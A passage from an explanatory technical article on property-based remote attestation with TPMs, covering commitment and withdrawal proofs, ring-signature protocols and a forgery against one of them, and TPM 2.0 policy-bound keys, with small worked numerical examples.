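The TPM has to compute two exponentiations and a signature. Camenisch explains that the TPM has few resources, so the designers of DAA moved as much work as they could to the host. Chen and colleagues followed the same approach but reported no running times.

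### Proving that the configuration is not on the withdrawn list

For the withdrawal check, the host proves that its cs differs from each of the τ withdrawn values cs_1, …, cs_τ. Chen and colleagues adapted the method from a 2003 protocol by Camenisch and Shoup for proving that two discrete logarithms are different. The method uses another generator f of the same group as g and h.

1. For each withdrawn value, both sides compute G_j = C/g^cs_j, which equals g^(cs − cs_j) · h^r.
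2. The host sends F = f^r.
3. It picks a random β and sends D_j = h^(r·β) · G_j^−β for each j.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it computed F and every D_j from the r inside C and a single β.
5. The verifier checks the proof and rejects the platform if any D_j is 1.

The powers of h in D_j cancel, leaving g^(β·(cs_j − cs)). If the configuration is on the list, one of these exponents is zero and its D_j is 1. The value F prevents the host from replacing r·β with another number. Such a substitution would leave a power of h in D_j, and a withdrawn configuration would no longer produce a 1.

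In the example with cs = 3, suppose the certifier has withdrawn 5 and 8. If β = 4, the host sends D_1 = 9^8 = 13 and D_2 = 9^9 = 2, both mod 23. Neither is 1, so the platform passes.

Each D_j is 204 bytes (1,632 bits), so a list of 50 entries takes 10,200 bytes. F and the proof add 515 bytes, for a total of about 10.7 kilobytes, more than eight times the size of the attestation. The host and the verifier also compute about two long exponentiations per entry, or roughly 100 each, while the TPM does no extra work.

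Real lists could easily be longer than 50 entries, because each entry is a whole configuration. The earlier program with ten patches has 1,024 versions, and each patch is missing from 512 of them. If the certifier had approved every version and then had to withdraw the 512 without a particular patch, every attestation would grow by 104 kilobytes.

The check also leaks cs whenever the list has at least two entries, because the host uses the same β for all of them. In the example, the verifier divides D_2 by D_1 and gets 9, which equals g^(β·(8 − 5)). Since it knows both withdrawn values, it can take the third root in the group to find g^β = 6, then use this to test any guess for cs. A guess of 3 gives D_1 = 6^(5 − 3) = 13, which matches the actual value, while a guess of 7 gives 16. The calculation is just as easy with real parameters, and a verifier with a list of known configurations could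 try them one by one.

A separate β for each entry would remove this leak. The host would then need two more answers per entry, which would increase the total size for 50 entries to about 18.6 kilobytes.

Even then, C and F together would hide the configuration less well than C alone does. F determines r, so anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could find r from F and then cs from C. To test a guess at cs without computing r, the verifier would have to decide whether F and C/g^cs have the same exponent. This is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is hard in such groups.

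A platform should also compare cs with the list before it replies, because if D_j is 1, the verifier learns exactly which withdrawn configuration the platform has.

Expiry dates would avoid the list, and Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signatures make them easier to use than in the earlier designs. One signature can cover several values, each with its own base like R0 and R1, and Camenisch mentions an expiry date as one such value. The holder can keep the date hidden and prove only that it has not passed. The verifier supplies today's date, so the platform doesn't need a reliable clock. The proof's size doesn't depend on how many configurations the certifier has withdrawn, but certificates still need to be renewed.

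### The security theorem

Chen and colleagues state that their protocol is secure in the random oracle model under the strong RSA and discrete logarithm assumptions. They define security as unforgeability and unlinkability. Unforgeability means that nobody can produce a valid attestation without a valid TPM and the configuration the platform actually has. Unlinkability means that the verifier cannot deduce the configuration from the attestation and its verification. This definition does not mention the withdrawal check, so it does not address the problem with β.

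Sadeghi and Stüble required a different kind of unlinkability, in which verifiers cannot tell whether two attestations came from the same platform. If the TPM signs with an ordinary key, a verifier can recognise that key the next time. To hide the platform as well as its configuration, the TPM must also use DAA.

The proof compares the real protocol with an ideal one in which a trusted party tells the verifier whether the platform has the property. For every feasible attack on the real protocol, the proof constructs an attack on the ideal one, and nobody can feasibly tell the results of the two attacks apart. Since an attacker can neither forge a property nor learn cs in the ideal protocol, it can do neither in the real one, except with negligible probability.

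The security of the certificates rests on the strong RSA assumption that, given a random number u, nobody can feasibly find an x and an e greater than 1 such that x^e = u mod n. This is stronger than the usual RSA assumption because the attacker may choose e, which is normally fixed. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya showed how to turn any successful forger of their signatures into an algorithm that solves this problem, but in their proof the algorithm's chance of success falls in proportion to the number of signatures the forger has seen. The proof therefore gives a much weaker guarantee to a certifier that has issued a million certificates than to one that has issued ten. Schäge's *Tight Proofs for Signature Schemes without Random Oracles* later gave the first proof that avoids this loss.

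The discrete logarithm assumption keeps the host from opening its commitment in two ways. A large quantum computer would break both assumptions.

The random oracle model treats the hash function that produces the challenge c as if it returned a random number for each new input. No real hash function does this, so a proof in this model is strong evidence of security but not a guarantee for any particular hash. Although the Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signature does not need the model, the protocol does, because the host computes its own challenge instead of waiting for one from the verifier.

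Later designs changed the mathematics but kept the same structure. *A property-based attestation protocol for TCM* (Feng and Qin, 2010) describes a version for the Trusted Cryptography Module, a Chinese counterpart of the TPM. The protocol uses bilinear pairings, functions that combine elements of two groups and make shorter certificates possible. *An efficient property-based authentication scheme in the standard model* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also uses pairings and gives a proof without random oracles. Yue, Wang and colleagues compared their scheme only with Feng and Qin's, which they considered more efficient than the 2006 protocol. Each attestation in their scheme consists of the TPM's signature and six group elements.

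Yue and colleagues also replaced the zero-knowledge withdrawal check with an online one. The verifier sends the commitment to the certifier, which uses its secret key to identify the configuration and looks it up in its records. This takes the same amount of work however long the list is, but the certifier has to be available for every attestation and learns the configuration of the platform each verifier is checking.

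The verifier cannot safely skip this lookup, even if the certifier has withdrawn nothing. One part of the certificate in this scheme is g^(ps/(γ + cs)), where γ is the certifier's secret. A platform can raise this part to the power ps′/ps to get the corresponding part of a certificate for any other property ps′. The rest of the certificate does not depend on the property, so the forged certificate satisfies the verifier's equations. Only the certifier's records can show that it never certified configuration cs for ps′.

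### What a dishonest host can do

In the 2006 protocol, a dishonest host cannot forge a property, but it can reveal its platform's configuration by sending cs and r to the verifier, which can check them against the commitment that the TPM signed. No protocol of this kind can prevent such a disclosure. Camenisch notes that a dishonest host can defeat DAA's privacy too, by adding an identifier to each of the TPM's messages. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the platform contains a trusted component, such as a service of a secure operating system, that keeps the configuration secret. The verifier doesn't have to trust this component, whereas it does have to trust Sadeghi and Stüble's attestation service.

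The owner can also choose to reveal cs and r, which gives the verifier the same information as binary attestation. The protocol makes binary attestation unnecessary, but a verifier with enough market power could still demand this information as a condition of service.

The protection against forgery depends on the security of the TPM. Someone who extracted a TPM's signing key could sign a commitment to any approved configuration and then produce a valid proof using a public certificate. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to the systems that certify TPM keys, which can put a compromised key on a revocation list. DAA has its own method for recognising compromised keys.

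The owner also has to trust the TPM, because the chip chooses r. A manufacturer could build chips that derive r from Nt and a secret the manufacturer keeps. The manufacturer could then calculate r for every attestation and test guesses of cs against C, while the chip's output looked normal to the owner. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017), in *Anonymous Attestation with Subverted TPMs*, studied this kind of threat for anonymous attestation. They noted that one can hardly tell whether a TPM follows the specified protocol, and designed a protocol that preserves privacy even when the TPM is subverted.

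## How can a platform hide in an agreed list when there is no certifier?

The designs described so far all depend on a certifier that both sides trust. Two people who want to connect their machines privately may not have one, or may prefer to judge for themselves which software is safe. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol for this case. Both sides agree on a candidate list of configurations that they accept as having the property. The platform then proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

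The published protocol has an error that lets a machine with a genuine TPM pass even if its configuration is not on the list. Replacing one component fixes this without making the message longer.

Chen and colleagues leave open how the two sides agree on the list. They suggest that the prover propose a list and the verifier pick a subset, much as a browser and a web server choose an encryption method. Either side can ask a third party for advice, and they don't have to ask the same one. The only authority they share is whoever certifies that a TPM's key belongs to a genuine TPM, and this authority learns nothing about configurations. Withdrawing a flawed configuration is easier than in the 2006 protocol, because the verifier leaves it off the next list.

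However, the verifier now has to do the certifier's work. If the earlier program has ten independent patches and the verifier accepts every combination of them, the list needs 1,024 entries.

### Ring signatures

The proof uses a ring signature, which shows that the holder of one key on a list signed a message, without revealing which key. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced the name in 2001 in *How to Leak a Secret*. In their example, a cabinet minister wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. The minister signs the story using the public keys of the whole cabinet and the minister's own private key. The journalist can check that a cabinet minister signed it but can only guess which one.

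Unlike a group signature, a ring signature has no designated party who can identify the signer. The other members of the ring need not agree to the signature or even know about it.

In the 2008 protocol, both sides calculate one public key for each entry on the candidate list, rather than using keys that belong to different people. The host is supposed to know the private key only for the entry that matches its configuration.

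### The protocol step by step

The platform and the verifier share the commitment parameters g, h, P and Q, and a list of configurations cs_1, …, cs_n. The verifier sends the platform a nonce.

1. As in the 2006 protocol, the TPM signs a commitment C = g^cs · h^r mod P together with the nonce, and gives the host the signature, C and r.
2. The host and the verifier each compute y_j = C/g^cs_j mod P for every entry on the list.
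3. The host makes a ring signature on the nonce, with y_1, …, y_n as the public keys and r as its private key.
4. The host sends C and both signatures, and the verifier checks the signatures.

Each y_j equals g^(cs − cs_j) · h^r. If cs_j is the platform's real configuration, the first factor is 1, so y_j = h^r. The ring signature scheme uses public keys of the form h^x, where x is the private key, so r is the private key for y_j.

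For example, take P = 23, Q = 11 and h = 2 as before, but g = 3. The list is {2, 5, 7}, the platform's configuration is 5, and the TPM picks r = 6. Then C = 3^5 · 2^6 mod 23 = 4, and dividing C by 3^2, 3^5 and 3^7 gives y = (3, 18, 2). The second number, 18, is 2^6 mod 23, so the host can sign with the key 6.

The ring signature itself comes from an appendix to *1-out-of-n Signatures from a Variety of Keys* (Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki, 2002). It relies on a fact from the earlier commitment example, that anyone who chooses the challenge first can produce a convincing answer without knowing the secret. The host therefore chooses the challenges for all the other entries and leaves only its own to the hash function:

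1. The host picks a random α and a random challenge c_i for every entry except its own. In the example, α = 5, c_1 = 4 and c_3 = 9.
2. It multiplies h^α by y_i^c_i for each of the other entries. The result is z = 2^5 · 3^4 · 2^9 mod 23 = 4.
3. It computes c as a hash of z, the nonce, the public keys and the parameters. Suppose c = 7.
4. It sets its own challenge so that all the challenges add up to c mod Q. This gives c_2 = 7 − 4 − 9 = 5 mod 11.
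5. It computes s = α − c_2 · r mod Q, which is 5 − 30 = 8 mod 11.
6. The signature is (s, c_1, …, c_n), or (8, 4, 5, 9).

The verifier computes h^s · y_1^c_1 · … · y_n^c_n, hashes the result with the same other inputs as before, and checks that the hash equals the sum of the challenges. In the example, 2^8 · 3^4 · 18^5 · 2^9 mod 23 is again 4, so the hash is 7. This matches the sum of the challenges, since 4 + 5 + 9 = 18, which is 7 mod 11.

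### Why the host must not know the logarithm of g

In this small group, 3 = 2^8, so g = h^a with a = 8. Suppose a platform has the unlisted configuration 9 and its TPM picks r = 1. Then C = 3^9 · 2 mod 23 = 13 and y = (4, 1, 18). None of the values in y equals h^r = 2, so r does not work as the private key for any of them.

A host that knows a = 8 can still calculate the private key for any entry j, which is r + a · (cs − cs_j) mod Q. The first public key is y_1 = g^(9 − 2) · h^1 = h^(8·7 + 1) = h^57. Since 57 = 2 mod 11, the private key is 2, and 2^2 = 4 matches y_1. The host signs with this key and passes as configuration 2.

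The verifier can safely choose g and h, because knowing a does not help it find cs. The platform only has to check that g and h each generate the group.

The TPM also has to use the right g. In the 2006 protocol, its signature covers the commitment parameters, but in the 2008 protocol it covers only C and the nonce. If the TPM accepted g from the host, a host with configuration 9 could supply g = 4 instead of g = 3. Since 4^9 and 3^5 are both 13 mod 23, the TPM would then sign a commitment to the listed configuration 5. An implementation would have to fix the parameters in the TPM or include them in the signature.

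### Two definitions of security

Chen and colleagues define security by two games. In the game for evidence authentication, the attacker picks a platform with a genuine TPM and an unlisted configuration. The attacker controls the platform's host and the network, may send requests to the TPM, and wins if the verifier accepts. The protocol provides evidence authentication if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

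The game for configuration privacy tests whether the verifier can identify the platform's real configuration in the list. Here the attacker controls the network and may take over other platforms, but the host and TPM of the platform under attack are honest. The attacker picks an entry and wins if it is the platform's configuration. The protocol provides privacy if no attacker can do noticeably better than a random guess, which succeeds with probability 1/n for a list of n entries. A short list therefore gives little protection, and a verifier can also narrow the possibilities by requesting several attestations against different lists.

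### Why unlimited computing power does not reveal the configuration

A verifier with unlimited computing power could find the private keys for all three public keys in the example. They are 8, 6 and 1, since 2^8 = 3, 2^6 = 18 and 2^1 = 2 mod 23. The keys wouldn't reveal the platform's configuration, because each one is the value of r that would have produced the same C if the platform had been in the corresponding configuration.

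The ring signature does not narrow the choice of entry either, because for each entry, exactly one value of α would have produced the same signature.

| Configuration | Public key y_j | r that gives C = 4 | α that gives the signature (8, 4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The TPM and the host choose r and α at random, so all three rows are equally consistent with the message. Even if someone later finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, recordings of old attestations will not reveal the configuration.

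The published proof of this result shows that any verifier able to do better than a random guess could also break either the hiding property of the commitment or the anonymity of the ring signature. Both properties hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### Why an unlisted configuration can pass

The proof of evidence authentication considers the ways a dishonest host could win. The verifier might repeat a nonce, but with 160-bit nonces and q runs of the protocol, the chance of this is at most q²/2^160, or about 1 in 2^80 after a trillion runs. The proof rules out forging the TPM's signature or the ring signature by assuming that both schemes are secure. If the host wins without a repeated nonce or a forgery, then according to the proof it must know a private key r′ for some listed entry. It could then open the commitment C in two ways and compute the value a, which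 would contradict the discrete logarithm assumption.

The mistake is in the assumption about the ring signature. Abe and colleagues define unforgeability for public keys that the signers have generated separately. In the attestation protocol, all the keys come from one commitment, and the host knows exactly how they are related. Substituting C/g^cs_j for each y_j in the verifier's calculation gives

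h^s · y_1^c_1 · … · y_n^c_n = h^s · C^(c_1 + … + c_n) · g^−(c_1·cs_1 + … + c_n·cs_n)

The result depends on the challenges only through two sums, the plain sum and the sum weighted by the configurations. A dishonest host can wait for the hash and then choose challenges that give both sums the values it needs. This means solving two linear equations with n unknowns, which is always possible if the list has at least two different entries. The forgery takes four steps:

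1. The host picks a random t and computes z = h^t mod P.
2. It hashes z with the usual inputs to get c.
3. It chooses challenges that add up to c and whose weighted sum is c · cs, both mod Q.
4. It computes s = t − c · r mod Q.

The platform with configuration 9 has r = 1 and y = (4, 1, 18). If t = 2, then z = 4. Suppose the hash is 7. The weighted sum must be 7 · 9 = 63 = 8 mod 11, and the challenges (3, 2, 2) work, because 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and 3·2 + 2·5 + 2·7 = 30 = 8 mod 11. The last step gives s = 2 − 7 = 6 mod 11. The verifier computes 2^6 · 4^3 · 1^2 · 18^2 mod 23 = 4, which equals z, so it accepts.

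The host used neither *a* nor any of the private keys. The signature proves only that the host can open *C* to some configuration, which every host can do because the TPM has just given it *cs* and *r*. Any machine with a genuine TPM can therefore pass, whatever software it runs, and larger parameters don't prevent this.

In this simple version, the verifier could divide the weighted sum by c and get 8/7 = 9 mod 11, which is the real configuration. The host can prevent this by multiplying z by a random power of g and adjusting the weighted sum to match, which makes the forgery look exactly like an honest signature.

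Abe and colleagues only sketched a security proof for this signature scheme. *DualRing* (Yuen, Esgin and colleagues, 2021) later gave a full proof for signatures with the same structure, but that proof also assumes honestly generated keys, so it doesn't apply to keys calculated from a single commitment.

### A ring signature that repairs the protocol

The main scheme of Abe and colleagues prevents this forgery because the host cannot choose the challenges. It has a separate answer s_j for each entry, and each challenge is a hash that depends on the entry before it:

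c_(j+1) = H(j + 1, y_1, …, y_n, nonce, h^s_j · y_j^c_j mod P)

The first entry follows the last, which closes the ring. In the original example, the host with configuration 5 starts from the second entry:

1. It picks α = 5 and hashes 2^5 mod 23 = 9. Suppose this gives c_3 = 4.
2. It picks s_3 = 3 and hashes 2^3 · 2^4 mod 23 = 13. Suppose this gives c_1 = 6.
3. It picks s_1 = 2 and hashes 2^2 · 3^6 mod 23 = 18. Suppose this gives c_2 = 9.
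4. It uses its private key to compute s_2 = α − c_2 · r = 5 − 54 = 6 mod 11.

The host sends c_1 and the three answers. The verifier starts with c_1, calculates the other challenges in turn and checks that it arrives back at c_1. At the second entry, it gets 2^6 · 18^9 mod 23 = 9, the number the host started with.

A host without any of the private keys could not complete the last step. The security proof runs a successful forger twice, changing the hash function's output at one point in the ring. This produces responses to two different challenges for the same entry, which reveal the private key as in the earlier commitment example. The calculation works regardless of how the public keys are related. If the platform's configuration is not on the list, the private key also reveals a, as in the original proof. A host that could forge this signature could therefore compute discrete logarithms.

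The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, as the 2006 protocol does. The signature still has n + 1 numbers, and its anonymity does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power.

### What a longer list costs

The TPM generates one random number, computes one commitment and makes one signature, however long the list is. For each attestation, the host and the verifier each do about one exponentiation per list entry. They also need g^cs_j for each entry, but they can compute these values once and reuse them until the list or the parameters change.

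Chen and colleagues suggest a 1,024-bit P and a 160-bit Q. Each number in the ring signature then takes 20 bytes, and C and an ordinary 2,048-bit TPM signature together add 384 bytes. A 1,024-bit P is too small by today's standards, so the table also gives sizes for 256-bit numbers. The last column is for a newer kind of proof on an elliptic curve, a type of group whose elements take 33 bytes. All sizes are in bytes.

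| Entries on the list | Ring signature, 160-bit numbers | With C and the TPM's signature | Ring signature, 256-bit numbers | One-out-of-many proof, 256-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 604 | 352 | 944 |
| 100 | 2,020 | 2,404 | 3,232 | 1,628 |
| 1,000 | 20,020 | 20,404 | 32,032 | 2,312 |

With the original parameters and a list of 43 entries, an attestation is as long as one in the 2006 protocol without the withdrawal check. But each entry on the candidate list adds only about a tenth of the length that each withdrawn configuration adds in the 2006 protocol.

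The list is practical for machines with a few dozen or a few hundred approved configurations. It would not work for the PC described earlier, with its three heavily patched programs, because the ring signature alone would take about 21 gigabytes.

Chen and colleagues left open the problem of finding a protocol whose messages grow more slowly than the list. *One-Out-of-Many Proofs* (Groth and Kohlweiss, 2015) gives a suitable method, which proves that at least one commitment on a list opens to 0. The prover does not need to know how to open the others. Each y_j is a commitment to cs − cs_j, which is 0 only for the platform's own configuration, so the method works in the attestation protocol without changing the TPM's part.

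The prover writes the position of the matching entry as a binary number and proves a statement about its digits. A list of 1,000 entries needs ten digits. Yuen and colleagues count four group elements and three numbers per digit, plus one more number for the whole proof. This gives the sizes in the table if the list is padded to the next power of two. Doubling the list adds one digit, which makes the proof 228 bytes longer. The proof is shorter than the ring signature with 256-bit numbers once the list has at least 43 entries, but the computation for both the prover and the verifier still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

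Yuen and colleagues' signatures are even shorter, at 855 bytes for 2,048 entries, compared with 2,540 for Groth and Kohlweiss's method. However, they compress a list of challenges that only needs to have the right sum, so the forgery described above would work on them too. Cryptographers now also call the task a set membership proof. Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Seiler define it as a zero-knowledge proof that a commitment contains some element of a public set, which is what the attestation protocol needs.

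### Letting the TPM check the list

Chen and colleagues also considered a much simpler design. The host gives the TPM the candidate list and the verifier's nonce. The TPM compares its configuration with the entries, then signs the list, the nonce and a bit that is 1 if it found a match and 0 if it didn't. The verifier learns only whether the configuration is on the list. This resembles Sadeghi and Stüble's extended TPM, except that the chip checks an agreed list instead of a certificate.

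They rejected this design because the TPM's work would grow with the list. A TPM has very little memory, so the list would have to be short or the host would have to send it in pieces, which would complicate the command and slow communication with the chip. They note that sorting the list would reduce comparisons to about log n. The chip would still have to read the whole list to sign it, and a list of 1,000 entries takes up 20,000 bytes.

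Memory may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. The chip could process one entry at a time, keeping only a running hash of the list and one bit recording whether it has found a match. Speed is a more serious objection, at least for long lists on a slow chip.

The simple design and the ring-signature protocol both need a new TPM command. With the simple design, the verifier receives a single signature of constant size, and there is no proof that a dishonest host could forge. For a list of ten or even a hundred entries, it seems a better choice than the ring-signature protocol, whose security proof missed a forgery that requires solving only two linear equations.

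## Which designs ran on TPMs as they were sold?

The 2006 and 2008 protocols needed a command that makes the TPM commit to its own registers and sign the result, which no TPM specification of the time included. Chen and colleagues noted in 2008 that TPMs already had all the necessary operations, since they could generate random numbers, compute powers modulo a prime and make signatures. A firmware change would have been enough to combine these into one command. But users cannot reprogram a TPM's firmware, so anyone who wanted property-based attestation on existing machines had to do without it.

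Some designs, such as the verification proxy and Sadeghi and Stüble's attestation service, use a separate program to translate configurations into properties. These work with TPMs as sold because they need only ordinary TPM reports. Later designs either record a property instead of a hash during start-up, or rely on a key that the TPM will use only in approved configurations.

### What the commit command in TPM 2.0 does

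TPM 2.0 has a command called TPM2_Commit, but it is not the missing one. According to the manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_commit(1)*, it performs the first part of an anonymous signature on an elliptic curve. The host names a signing key d and supplies a point P1 and the data for a second point B. The TPM picks a secret random number r and returns the following results, which *Class CommitResponse*, the documentation for a Java library, lists:

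- K = [d]B
- L = [r]B
- E = [r]P1
- a counter value, which identifies r when the host asks the TPM to finish the signature

The notation [r]B means B added to itself r times. It is the elliptic-curve counterpart of h^r in the earlier formulas.

L and E correspond to T in the earlier zero-knowledge proof, the message that fixes the prover's random numbers before the challenge arrives. TPM2_Commit therefore prepares a proof that the TPM knows the key d, not a commitment C to the configuration. None of its inputs, as listed in tpm2-tss' *Esys_Commit(3)*, selects a register. A host could supply cs or any other number as the data for B, so the result would not show what the registers hold.

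wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* counts eight new commands in version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification. All eight are for signatures and key exchange that resist quantum computers, so they do not fill the gap either.

### Recording a property during start-up

Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble (2007), in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software*, changed the start-up sequence instead of the TPM. As Chen and colleagues summarise the design, the TPM stores values that represent properties, such as the public key associated with a property certificate, in place of the hashes of files. In outline, it works as follows:

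1. The firmware measures the boot loader and extends a register with its hash, as in binary attestation.
2. The boot loader hashes the kernel and looks for a property certificate that matches.
3. If it finds a valid one, it extends a register with the certifier's public key instead of the kernel's hash.
4. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs the nonce and the registers with its ordinary command.
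5. The verifier checks the boot loader against a reference value and checks that the next entry is the key for the property it wants.

In the toy PC, the register holds 149 once the firmware has measured the boot loader. Suppose the certifier's key for "debug access is off" has the hash 600. The boot loader finds a certificate for the kernel, whose hash is 230, and extends the register with 600, which gives (37 × 149 + 600) mod 1000 = 113. If the vendor patches the kernel and its hash becomes 671, the register still ends at 113 and data sealed to that value stays available, provided the certifier has approved the new kernel. If the boot loader records 0 for a kernel without a certificate, the register ends at 513.

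The virtual TPM that Sadeghi and colleagues described a year later uses the same substitution inside a virtual machine.

Chen and colleagues point out that the platform still has to attest the boot loader itself by its exact hash. Correcting the spelling mistake in the boot loader therefore changes the final value from 113 to 394. The verifier needs reference values for the firmware and the boot loader, but not for every kernel. It also has to trust the boot loader more than in binary attestation, where the boot loader only has to report a hash correctly. Here the boot loader also checks certificates, and a bug in that code could let an unapproved kernel pass.

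*Privacy-Preserving Remote Attestation Protocol*, a master's thesis by George (2021), describes a protocol that hides entries in the measurement log instead of translating them. It is meant for vehicles and power grids that run software from several vendors, each of which should be able to check its own programs without seeing the others'. The verifier needs an entry for every program to recompute the register values, so the platform keeps all the entries but blinds each hash with a random value before recording it. The verifier receives all the blinded hashes, recomputes the registers and compares them with the TPM's signed report. For its own program, it also receives a zero-knowledge proof that links the blinded entry to the program's real hash.

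George built a prototype for TPM 2.0, measured it on Intel and ARM processors, and found that attestation used more resources than it does with an ordinary log. The design solves a narrower problem than property-based attestation because each vendor still learns the exact version of its own software.

Blinding at start-up could also supply the commitment that the 2006 and 2008 protocols need. A boot loader could compute C from the kernel's hash and a random r, extend a register with the hash of C, and pass r to the host. An ordinary TPM report would then cover C, and the host could prove that the committed value has a certificate or is on an agreed list. The verifier would have to trust the boot loader as well as the TPM, as it does in the design by Kühn and colleagues. That design also requires the platform to choose a property or a certifier before it starts, which this one would not.

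### Preventing a return to an old version

Translation can hide a return to an older, vulnerable kernel. Suppose kernel 230 has a serious bug and kernel 671 fixes it. In binary attestation, the two kernels produce different register values, so a verifier can stop accepting the old value. After translation, both produce 113. An owner who reinstalls kernel 230 along with its old certificate passes attestation, and the TPM releases any data sealed to 113. The boot loader runs before the machine has a network connection, so it cannot easily check whether the certifier has withdrawn a certificate.

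In *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture*, Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009) proposed a design that requires no contact with a trusted third party and remains secure even if the TPM's owner is dishonest. They said that existing approaches did not achieve this. Security against a dishonest owner matters because the owner often has a reason to cheat, and also has physical access to the machine and administrative control of the TPM.

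Rollback protection usually relies on a hardware counter that can only increase. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which each update raises the counter and the system checks stored data against the counter's current value. Restoring an old disk image does not help an attacker, because the counter is not on the disk.

The certifier could include a security number in each property certificate. Suppose it gives kernel 230 the number 4 and kernel 671 the number 5. When the boot loader first starts 671, it raises the counter to 5. If the owner later reinstalls 230, the boot loader records 0 because 4 is less than 5, so the register ends at 513 instead of 113.

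Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a similar counter in current firmware for small Arm processors. Developers keep the security number separate from the version number and raise it only when a release fixes a security flaw. Users can go back to an earlier release with the same security number if, for instance, a new feature causes trouble.

A local counter prevents rollback but does not force the owner to upgrade. A machine that has never started kernel 671 still has its counter at 4, so it continues to pass with the flawed kernel. To reject such a machine, the verifier needs its security number, or the machine has to receive notice from elsewhere that a newer version exists.

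Korthaus and colleagues also applied their architecture to Mobile Trusted Modules, the counterpart of TPMs for phones. These support secure boot, in which a device refuses to start unapproved software instead of just recording it. In a property-based secure boot, the device would start any software with the required property. The researchers considered this especially important for human users, who could then rely on the system being in a trustworthy state if it had started.

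### Keys that work only in approved configurations

TPM 2.0 made another approach possible, in which the TPM creates a signing key that never leaves the chip and works only when the registers satisfy a policy. If a certifier controls the policy, a signature made with the key shows that the platform is in an approved configuration. *ZEKRO* (2023), by researchers at the Technical University of Denmark and the company Ubitech, applies this idea to a prover and a verifier that do not trust each other. It aims to convince the verifier that the prover's state is correct without revealing that state. The researchers published an implementation that runs with either a software TPM or a Linux machine's hardware TPM.

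The TPM represents a policy as a single hash. When the host wants to use a key, it opens a session whose hash starts at zero. The TPM extends this hash with each condition it has checked, much as it extends a register. It allows the host to use the key if the final hash matches the one stored with the key. The command TPM2_PolicyPCR extends the session's hash with the current values of chosen registers. TPM2_PolicyAuthorize checks that a named authority has signed the current hash, then resets the hash to zero and extends it with the authority's public key.

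To attest to a property with these commands, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The certifier examines the approved configurations and signs the policy hash for each.
2. The TPM creates a signing key whose policy names only the certifier's public key.
3. The TPM signs a description of the new key. The verifier uses it to check that the key has the right policy, cannot leave the chip and does not also accept a password.
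4. For each attestation, the verifier sends a nonce.
5. The TPM extends the session with its current register values, and the host supplies the certifier's signature on the result.
6. The TPM checks the certifier's signature and replaces the session's hash with one that depends only on the certifier's key. This matches the key's policy, so the TPM signs the nonce.

With the toy hash, the original PC extends its session from 0 to 743. The certifier has signed 743, so the TPM resets the session to 0 and extends it with the certifier's key, which gives 600. After the boot loader is patched, the session goes to 24 and then to 600 in the same way. The signing key's policy is 600, so the key works in both cases, and the verifier can't tell from the signature whether the boot loader was patched. The session never reaches 600 unless the certifier has signed the current state.

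This does what the 2006 protocol does, with standard commands and without a separate zero-knowledge proof. Steps 1 to 3 happen in advance, and the attestation is a single signature. The signature takes 64 bytes on a common 256-bit elliptic curve or 256 bytes with 2,048-bit RSA, compared with 1,264 bytes for the 2006 protocol. The signature's size doesn't depend on the number of approved configurations. The operating system cannot copy the key, although it could in Sadeghi and Stüble's group-signature design.

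The certifier can attach a label such as "debug access is off" to each signature, so one public key can serve several properties. The certifier can also approve components separately if the platform measures them into different registers. The session reads one register and obtains the certifier's approval before reading the next. As with component certificates, the certifier makes far fewer signatures this way.

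Withdrawing an approval is as difficult as withdrawing a property certificate. TPM 2.0 policies can also compare a counter with a fixed number, which helps prevent rollback. The certifier could approve 743 only while the counter is at most 4, and the update could raise the counter to 5. The TPM, rather than a boot loader, would then enforce the rule. An owner could not reset the counter by deleting and recreating it, because a new counter in TPM 2.0 starts no lower than the highest value any deleted counter reached. But an owner could keep the counter at 4 by blocking the update.

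### Pairing-based protocols

The pairing-based protocols by Feng and Qin and by Yue and colleagues are no easier to run on existing chips than the 2006 protocol. The version by Yue and colleagues gives the TPM more work, because the chip also requests, checks and stores the property certificate and passes parts of it to the host.

The length of Yue and colleagues' attestations, which they describe as shorter than those of earlier protocols, depends on the size of the group. The group has n elements, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who can factor n can remove the random part of the commitment and test guesses of the configuration, so n has to be as large as an RSA modulus. If n has 2,048 bits, as in the 2006 protocol, each group element takes at least 256 bytes. The six elements in an attestation take at least 1,536 bytes even without the TPM's signature, which is more than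 a complete attestation takes in the 2006 protocol.

### Direct anonymous attestation

DAA addresses a different privacy problem and, unlike the commitment command, became part of the TPM specification. Version 1.2 included it, and TPM 2.0 has an elliptic-curve version, ECDAA, which uses TPM2_Commit. DAA hides which TPM signed a report, but an ordinary report still shows the verifier the platform's configuration. Chen and colleagues called this kind of anonymity "completely orthogonal" to the aims of their 2006 protocol.

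| Design | Works with the commands of existing TPMs | What the verifier learns about the configuration | Whether the verifier can recognise the TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary attestation | Yes | Everything the platform measured | Yes |
| Binary attestation with DAA | Yes, if the chip includes DAA | Everything the platform measured | Not from the signature |
| 2006 and 2008 protocols | No | That it has the property | Yes, unless the TPM signs with DAA |
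| Property recorded at start-up | Yes | The exact firmware and boot loader, and the property of the rest | Yes, unless the TPM signs with DAA |
| Policy-bound key | Yes, with TPM 2.0 | That it has the property | Yes, unless the key is an ECDAA key |

Based on the last row, TPM 2.0 commands might be able to hide both the chip and its configuration. An ECDAA key can carry a policy like any other key. The issuer of the key's anonymous credential would have to check the policy before issuing it, because the verifier would not see which key had signed.

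### What the adoption record shows

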